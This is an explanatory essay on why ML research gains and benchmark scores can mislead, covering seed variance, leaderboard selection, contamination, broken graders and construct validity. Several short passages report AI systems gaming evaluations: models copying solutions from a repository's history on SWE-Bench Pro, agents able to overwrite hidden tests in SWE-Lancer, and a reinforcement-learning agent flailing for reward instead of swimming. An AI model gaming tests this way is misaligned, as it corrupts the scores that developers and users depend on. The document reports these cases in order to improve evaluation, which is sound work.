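Sometimes researchers can't tell whether a gain is real because nobody has run the necessary comparison. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one.

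Between them, the papers also tested their methods on 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers. Their measurements of speed were inconsistent too. Three papers gave different counts of the operations needed to run the same network on the same images: 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. Blalock and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which method was best or how much progress the field had made in three decades.

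They then pruned more than 800 networks to see how much these differences matter. Choosing which weights to remove from across the whole network gave more accurate results for a given size, while pruning each layer separately did better for a given theoretical speed. A paper that reported only size or only speed could therefore make either approach look better.

The starting network mattered too. The researchers trained two networks of the same design with different learning rates, then pruned both with the same two methods. On one network the methods performed about equally, and on the other the whole-network method was clearly better when pruning removed many weights. Many papers try to allow for different starting points by reporting the change in accuracy from the original network, but this correction didn't solve the problem. In one especially unstable case, two runs of the same method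 with different seeds ended at 88% and 61% accuracy.

### How large a gain chance can produce

If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If two equally good models each answer a separate set of 500 such questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so one can easily score three points higher by chance. This error is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both.

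Choosing a winner adds a bias. Suppose a developer builds ten variants that would all score 70% on an endless supply of questions, tests each one on 500 questions and reports the best result. If their errors are independent, then

expected best score ≈ true score + 1.54 × standard error

The multiplier 1.54 is the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The best variant is therefore likely to score about 73%, three points above its true level, and would probably fall to about 70% on new questions. The multiplier rises to 1.87 for 20 variants and 2.51 for 100. Variants that take the same test tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from choosing the best of ten is about 2 points instead of 3.

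Picking the best of several variants inflates the score much more on small tests. On 30 questions with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points, and the best of ten equally good variants would score about 64% on average.

These formulas cover only the random variation in which questions are on the test and how a finished model answers them. Training the same method again with a different random seed adds more variation, which a longer test can't remove. This is a serious problem in reinforcement learning, for example when a program earns rewards for making a simulated cheetah run.

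Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm on the cheetah task ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. A difference this large should appear only about once in 600 tests when both groups come from the same algorithm, as these did.

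There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of them may look striking by luck. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Five was still a high number at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five runs or fewer, and so had their own paper. They also found that some researchers had reported only the best few of their runs.

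Details that papers often leave out had large effects as well. Henderson and colleagues ran three published programs for the same algorithm, TRPO, with the same settings on the cheetah task, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. On a hopping task, the reward for another algorithm, PPO, was 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one. Someone who used a low-scoring program or network as a baseline could have reported a large gain without a better algorithm.

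Newer software makes experiments easier to repeat but doesn't remove the variation between random seeds. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator in which five training runs with the same seed produced matching learning curves, but five runs with different seeds still varied widely. A researcher can therefore reproduce a result exactly even if it depends on a lucky seed.

### Faster training for language models

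Untuned baselines are still a problem in research on large language models. An optimiser is the rule for updating a model's weights at each training step, and AdamW has long been the usual choice. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming that these make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 0.5 billion, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped much. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. They measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach the same loss:

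speed-up = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the new optimiser needs

Many claims that other optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW reflected a poorly tuned baseline. For one common AdamW baseline, correcting the learning rate alone made training a small model up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones, including Muon and Soap, fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

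A speed-up of 1.1 means about 9% less training text, which could still save a lot of money on a large model. But each step with these optimisers can take up to 10% more computing, which might cancel most of the saving. The largest models also did no better on ordinary benchmarks with Muon (67.0% on average) than with AdamW (67.2%).

Wen and colleagues found two further ways to get the ranking wrong. One is to give every optimiser the same settings. For example, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion. The other is to stop training early, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls near the end.

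Even careful studies can disagree. Semenov and colleagues tested optimisers in the same year and ranked two others above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the experiments that Semenov's team tuned most thoroughly processed far less text per step, which suited different optimisers. Both rankings may be right for the hardware and settings each team used.

Nobody has settled how Muon compares with AdamW in much larger models. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that predicts Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is far larger than any model they trained. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, which is some evidence that Muon remains useful at that size, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

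### Reasoning gains on 30 questions

In early 2025, many researchers used reinforcement learning to try to improve the mathematical reasoning of small language models. They often measured progress on AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics contest, so one extra correct answer raised a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing models 20 times each. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so its answers change with the random seed. On the small tests, the standard deviation of scores across runs was 5 to 15 points. Running a model on different computers changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, changed scores by up to 15.

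The researchers then retested published models under the same conditions, using settings suited to each model and running each small test ten times. The models below all started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill and received further training with reinforcement learning. AIME'25 is the following year's contest.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (baseline) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
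| Open-RS (three versions) | 28.9–31.3% | 21.3–24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of Open-RS reported gains of 10 to 15%, but these almost disappeared in a fair comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found clear improvements across the tests only for DeepScaleR.

They also describe STILL-3's improvement as not significant, which seems too strict for AIME'24 alone. The spread between runs was about 5 points for both models, so with ten runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 6-point gain. But the gain was only 1.7 points on AIME'25, so STILL-3 may have improved on the 30 AIME'24 questions without becoming much better at similar ones. More runs on AIME'24 can't rule this out, because they repeat the same questions.

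Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from examples how to reason. It raised one base model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 64% to 79%, but the developer's own instruction-trained version of that model scored 83%. Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, was an exception, beating the corresponding instruction-trained model on five of the six tests.

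The most consistent gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, here usually written by a stronger model. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. These gains are much too large to be due to chance. But OpenThinker had extra solutions to learn from, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of that data than of the training method.

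These were all small models with publicly available weights. The results are good evidence that many published recipes added little, but they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning at large companies, which can use far more computing power and much stronger starting models.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Companies also compare their models on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes.

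*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model on LMArena, publish the best score and withdraw the others. One company tested 27 variants before a release. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* identifies the company as Meta and the release as Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

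Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain that large if each variant gets many votes. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is roughly

350 / √n points

With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 20 equally good variants would gain about 12 points by luck. For luck to produce a 50-point gain, each variant would need fewer than 200 votes. With more votes, much of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

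Choosing the variant that people prefer isn't a statistical mistake, but the score misleads people if the company releases a different variant, or if voters prefer a style of answer that isn't more useful. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for this leaderboard. The ordinary version did significantly worse.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanks the researchers and promises improvements, but disputes some of their figures. In particular, it rejects the claim that private testing can raise a score by more than 100 points. The Decoder reports a gain of around 100 points for ten nearly identical variants. Luck could produce that gain only if each variant had about 30 votes, so LMArena has good reason to doubt that it is typical.

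The leaderboard's operators also say that 40.9% of its models are open, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma. That correction affects the argument about which companies benefit, but not the bias from publishing only the best score. The operators could remove the part of this bias that comes from luck by scoring the chosen variant only on votes cast after it was chosen.

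The top of the ranking can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM on older data from the site. Removing two of 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two versions were nearly tied, so first place was weak evidence of which was better.

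### The benchmark lottery

A ranking of methods can change with the choice of tasks, even when every score is accurate. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper, named this problem after the luck involved in whether a method suits the tasks its field happens to use. The paper examines the problem in collections of language, image and reinforcement-learning tasks.

The results from Henderson and colleagues make a good example. They tested four algorithms on four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a hopper, a walker and a swimmer. If we average the rewards over different selections of these tasks, each algorithm can come first:

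| Tasks in the average | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, hopper | **3,335** | 3,217 | 2,110 | 2,879 |
| Cheetah, hopper, walker | 2,750 | **2,906** | 2,431 | 2,895 |
| All four | 2,071 | 2,192 | 1,876 | **2,198** |
| Hopper, walker, swimmer | 1,082 | 1,627 | **2,084** | 1,916 |

The narrow wins for ACKTR and PPO could easily be chance. The contrast between DDPG and TRPO is real, since DDPG earned about four times as much reward as TRPO on the cheetah task, while TRPO earned about seven times as much as DDPG on the swimmer task. The overall ranking also depends on how the scores are combined, because rewards for the swimmer are so small that they hardly affect the average. TRPO has the lowest average reward over all four tasks, but it comes first if we rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks.

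A high score also doesn't guarantee the behaviour that people wanted. In the swimmer task, an algorithm could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. Henderson and colleagues show this in a video, and recommend that researchers report both an algorithm's rewards and what it has learned to do.

The same problem affects language models and AI agents. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) notes that when many models are compared, even modest changes to the set of tasks can change which one wins. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests whether a few tasks can replace a full benchmark to save money. With randomly chosen tasks, the worst-case rank correlation between the short and full versions was 0.54, where 1 would mean an identical order. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty raised the worst case to 0.87 and the average to 0.94.

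These figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, which is itself someone's selection of tasks. It makes sense for a buyer to choose tasks close to the intended use, but a general claim that one model is better than another should hold across many reasonable selections.

### Which innovations survived

A field can advance even if many of its papers report exaggerated gains, and several of these re-examinations found methods that work. Blalock and colleagues found strong evidence that pruning can greatly shrink a network with little or no loss of accuracy. Removing the weights closest to zero, an idea from 1989 that researchers reintroduced in 2015, remains effective. However, pruning usually helps less than switching to a better network design.

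Mult-VAE, one of the seven neural recommenders, beat the best simple baseline by 10 to 20%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tuned SLIM, a linear method from 2011, as a stronger baseline. Mult-VAE, with its originally reported settings, still scored up to 5% higher on some measures, but had almost no advantage on the measure they had tuned SLIM for. It was a real advance in some respects, though a much smaller one than the first comparison suggested.

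The better new optimisers also kept some of their reported advantage. Muon, Soap and similar methods treat a layer's weights as a table instead of adjusting each weight separately, and for models under about half a billion parameters they were consistently around 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and the 1.4-fold speedup they claimed was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Readers who can't repeat an experiment can at least check whether the researchers tuned the baseline.

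An improvement in an unfair comparison can also be real but credited to the wrong cause. In metric learning, a better starting network did match more images correctly, even if the new method added little. Someone who only wants a working system may not care which part helped, but a researcher deciding what to build on needs to know, because the old method could have used the better network or learning rate too. Gains from lucky seeds, or from picking the highest of many scores that differ only by chance, help neither of them.

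Equal treatment is hard to define when methods work best with different settings. In the metric-learning study, FastAP performed poorly with small groups of training images but matched the other methods on bird images when the groups were larger. A re-examination can therefore also underrate a method, especially if it fixes a setting that affects that method more than the others.

The researchers didn't choose these fields at random and may have picked ones where they already suspected problems, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of reported gains in machine learning would disappear. Musgrave and colleagues credit deep networks with dramatic improvements in nearly every area of computer vision. Their criticism concerns the much smaller differences between methods that already used such networks.

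## Leaked answers, wrong answer keys and faulty scoring

Even a comparison that treats every system equally can mislead if one system was trained on the test questions or if the scoring program accepts wrong answers. Training on test questions is called contamination. It is one form of leakage, a broader term common in other sciences for any flaw in the data that gives a model clues it wouldn't have in real use. For example, scans of the same patient may appear in both the training and test data.

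A field can also gradually overfit to one test set. If hundreds of teams keep the changes that raise their scores on the same questions, some of those changes will help only on those questions, even if no model trains on the test set.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly. If its true accuracy is 60%, it scores

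0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

or 68%. In general, if a share ℓ has leaked and the true accuracy is a, the score is ℓ + (1 − ℓ)a. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gains only two points from the same leak, so leaked questions make weak and strong models look more alike. They can also reverse a ranking, since the 68% would beat an uncontaminated model that scores an honest 65%.

Anyone who knew ℓ could work backwards to the true accuracy, but most companies don't publish their training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions can get into it. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or it may copy blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Question-and-answer sets for fine-tuning may include similar items, and some developers add test questions on purpose. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts it as contamination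 when a model trains on different questions from the same source as the test.

### Leakage in scientific research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which leakage affected 294 papers. It sorts leakage into eight types in three groups. Researchers may fail to keep training and test data apart, give the model information it shouldn't have, or test it on cases that differ from those their claim is about. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

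The share of affected papers varied widely between reviews. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, lists leakage in 27 of the 71 papers covered by one medical review and in all 62 covered by one in radiology. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound and warn that it doesn't come from a systematic sample, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is across science.

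Kapoor and Narayanan looked in detail at the prediction of civil wars, where they found 12 papers that had tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors such as national income. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four papers, all of which had appeared in leading journals.

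In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. If the data used to fill gaps includes which countries later had wars, the filled-in values may partly reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and ran the models again. In three papers the complex models were no longer better, and in the fourth their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leakage had helped both kinds of model, but the complex ones were better at exploiting false patterns.

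### New questions in the old style

When nobody can inspect the training data, researchers can write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two famous tests of image recognition, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took new photographs from the original sources and had people label them under the original instructions. A fall in accuracy could then have three causes:

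old score − new score = fitting to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, their scores lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new one. The best model led AlexNet, a much older network, by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. If years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that such fitting had raised every model's old score by a similar amount.

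The researchers thought the new images were probably harder than the old ones. They had tried to match the two sets on the share of workers who agreed that each image matched its label. When they instead chose the new images with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching of new pictures to the original test was biased. Most pictures got judgments from only about ten workers, so an unclear picture could get high agreement by luck. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear pictures than the original test, so more of them got into the new test this way. After correcting for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A score of 83% on ImageNet therefore depended heavily on how people had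 picked the pictures, but the progress from older models to newer ones was real.

Language models are a harder case because the questions may be in their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new ones. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, aiming to match the number of steps in the old ones. A second person solved each problem, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

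Several checks suggested that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication, and so couldn't have been trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

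Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of two model families, Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. For a model that scores around 80%, chance could produce a difference of about three points, so drops smaller than that may be due to chance. Even the models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

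Almost every model lost a similar amount on ImageNet, so the ranking stayed much the same, but the losses on GSM1k were uneven, which means GSM8k scores had overstated the ability of some model families more than others. Contamination was probably only part of the reason. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop further, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and one group of models that had trained on a few GSM8k problems showed almost no drop.

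### Reworded questions in the training data

If training helps a model with every question of a certain style, testing it on new questions in that style won't reveal the effect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such training in Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the initial training text and all of the later training data for items that would teach a model to solve a test question, even in completely different wording.

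They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the harder problems in a test from the competition site CodeForces. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, but standard filters mostly look for matching strings of text. The best standard filter Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of the reworded CodeForces items.

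The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code is likely to contain such a function. A model that learned to write one from ordinary programs has a real skill. Its score is misleading if readers take it as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

The researchers tested this by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half that wasn't reworded. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo scored near chance there, so that benchmark may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. Training on similar text that didn't contain the same problems produced no gain.

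Accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the researchers estimate for real training data. But they found no reworded MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore shows how much contamination at that rate could raise accuracy, but it doesn't measure the effect on any published score.

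They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's training data. The developers have since corrected this. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score about 70% if it remembered every leaked answer. In practice the effect may be much smaller. When Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately trained Olmo on half of ZebraLogic, its accuracy on those questions rose by only 11.5 points.

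### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported bugs in public Python projects, using tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released it in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

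Engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests ran only if the solution had a function called "get_annotation", so they rejected correct fixes that used another name. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked fixes for three.

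The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited problems that its model found hard. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Models that had seen the answers could get past some of these faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had added this setting. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by slightly less than that in the previous six months.

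OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem, and Gemini needed only a task's ID. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much memorization raised each model's score.

OpenAI had recommended a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

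A model that failed every broken task in SWE-Bench Pro could score no higher than about 70%, yet the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. Models may have passed others by guessing the hidden requirement or finding the answer. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's stored history. When the company switched to another test, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 to 76 points on the company's overall index and overtook one of Anthropic's agents.

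### Graders that accept empty or wrong results

Scoring an agent is harder than marking a multiple-choice test, because a program has to judge edited files, bookings or working software. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the intended ability, and seven had graders that could pass an agent that had not completed the task.

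| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | 100% is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
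| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking hasn't changed, so it can't distinguish a refusal from no response. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%, which is lower than the score of an agent that does nothing.

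The natural baseline for τ-bench is 38%, and a reader who assumes it is zero will overrate the agent. This doesn't make every score 38 points too high, because an agent that refuses for the right reasons deserves credit. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is what a cheating agent could score, not a score that any real agent achieved. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from re-examining code that an existing system had written.

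Zhu and colleagues also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a "SLEEP" command. The grader searched the database's log for that word, so agents could pass even if the command never ran. This fault alone had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores, most of all for the best models. In a December 2026 study, Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remain unresolved.

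Agreement between models finds only some of the errors. Experts had already corrected 85 of the keys, and all 12 models had disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. With the 29 newly found errors, about 2% of the questions are known to have had wrong keys. These could account for a fifth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 90%, though they matter little for one that scores 60%. A model that has memorised a wrong key can also gain a point by giving a false answer.

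Experts also make mistakes when they write problems in their own fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's disputed answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

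Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but not lower it. This is a small concern here because most of the answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to get right by chance. Leakage is harder to rule out because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

Technical faults can also lower scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested the model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. On the same science questions, the model scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch AI attributes such differences to problems like answers being cut off and settings being transmitted incorrectly.

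### Private and regularly renewed tests

Keeping a test secret is the most direct protection against contamination. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They still had to send the questions to companies to test the companies' models, so they kept a few extra questions in reserve in case the others leaked.

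Keeping a test secret makes its other faults harder to find. Outsiders could correct MMLU's answer key because they could read the questions, but similar errors in a private test might remain for years. Readers also have to trust whoever runs the test, who may have a commercial interest in the result. TheoPhysEval published all its problems, so anyone can check them, but future models may be trained on them.

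Another approach is to keep adding new questions. *PHYRD* (2026) has 106 theoretical physics problems, and its developers plan to add more, each dated and based on new research. A model can't have trained on a paper that appeared after its training ended. But scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. Even Recht and colleagues' careful copy of ImageNet was harder than the original, so a renewed test can measure progress only if someone also runs the older models on the new questions.

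OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained people grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish audit results, checks for leakage, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions. A private benchmark could publish most of this without revealing its questions, though describing the hidden requirements might give some of them away.

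## Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are secret, its answer key is correct and its scoring program is sound. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, introduces the concept with an example from LinkedIn, which tells some people who play its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The timer may be accurate, but finishing a sudoku quickly is poor evidence of intelligence.

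### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result. Models' scores on the 30-question mathematics contest varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, so the contest is unreliable even if its questions represent mathematics well. The sudoku timer gives consistent results but is a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test.

An unreliable test can't be a very valid one, because part of each score is noise. If reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, then

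correlation between score and ability ≤ √reliability

If a test's reliability is 0.49, its scores can't correlate above 0.7 with any ability. Adding questions or runs raises this limit, but doesn't make the test measure a different ability. For example, timing people on more sudokus gives a more reliable measure of how fast they solve sudokus, but doesn't make it an intelligence test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two checks that psychologists use. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, so two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity means that those benchmarks agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else, such as a geography quiz. If mathematics scores follow geography scores just as closely, the scores don't show that the benchmarks measure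 mathematics in particular.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. After each message from the other person, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Its answers are as good as an intelligent person's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

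Nobody could build this machine, because its table would be too large. Covering conversations of only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, would take 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system of realistic size that handles a huge variety of new questions must therefore be doing more than looking up answers, although we can't tell from its score what it is doing.

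The answers to MMLU's 14,042 four-option questions would fit in about 3.5 kilobytes. A lookup table could therefore get the same score as a capable model on a published test, which is why performance (what a system did on the test) is only evidence of capability (what it can do).

Performance can also fall short of capability. A model may solve a problem but be marked wrong because it put the answer in the wrong format. A tester can separate problem-solving from formatting by testing the format alone with trivial questions, or by letting the model try again.

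### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often developers of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

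The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its developers drew. Two people separately coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, they would give the same answer about 76% of the time, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

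Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. For 12.3%, the developers chose all the tasks by convenience, using whatever data was easy to get, and for another 27.0% they chose some tasks this way, though elsewhere the review gives 27.0% as the combined total. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

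Convenience sampling can subtly distort a test. Contests that ban calculators, such as AIME, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still fail when the same problems contain larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers. Developers should define the ability they want to measure, control for other skills that affect the score, and choose tasks that represent the ability's whole range. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, and report statistical uncertainty. They should also study the errors models make, since a benchmark for reasoning is suspect if most failures come from misread instructions, and explain why the benchmark supports the claims they base on it.

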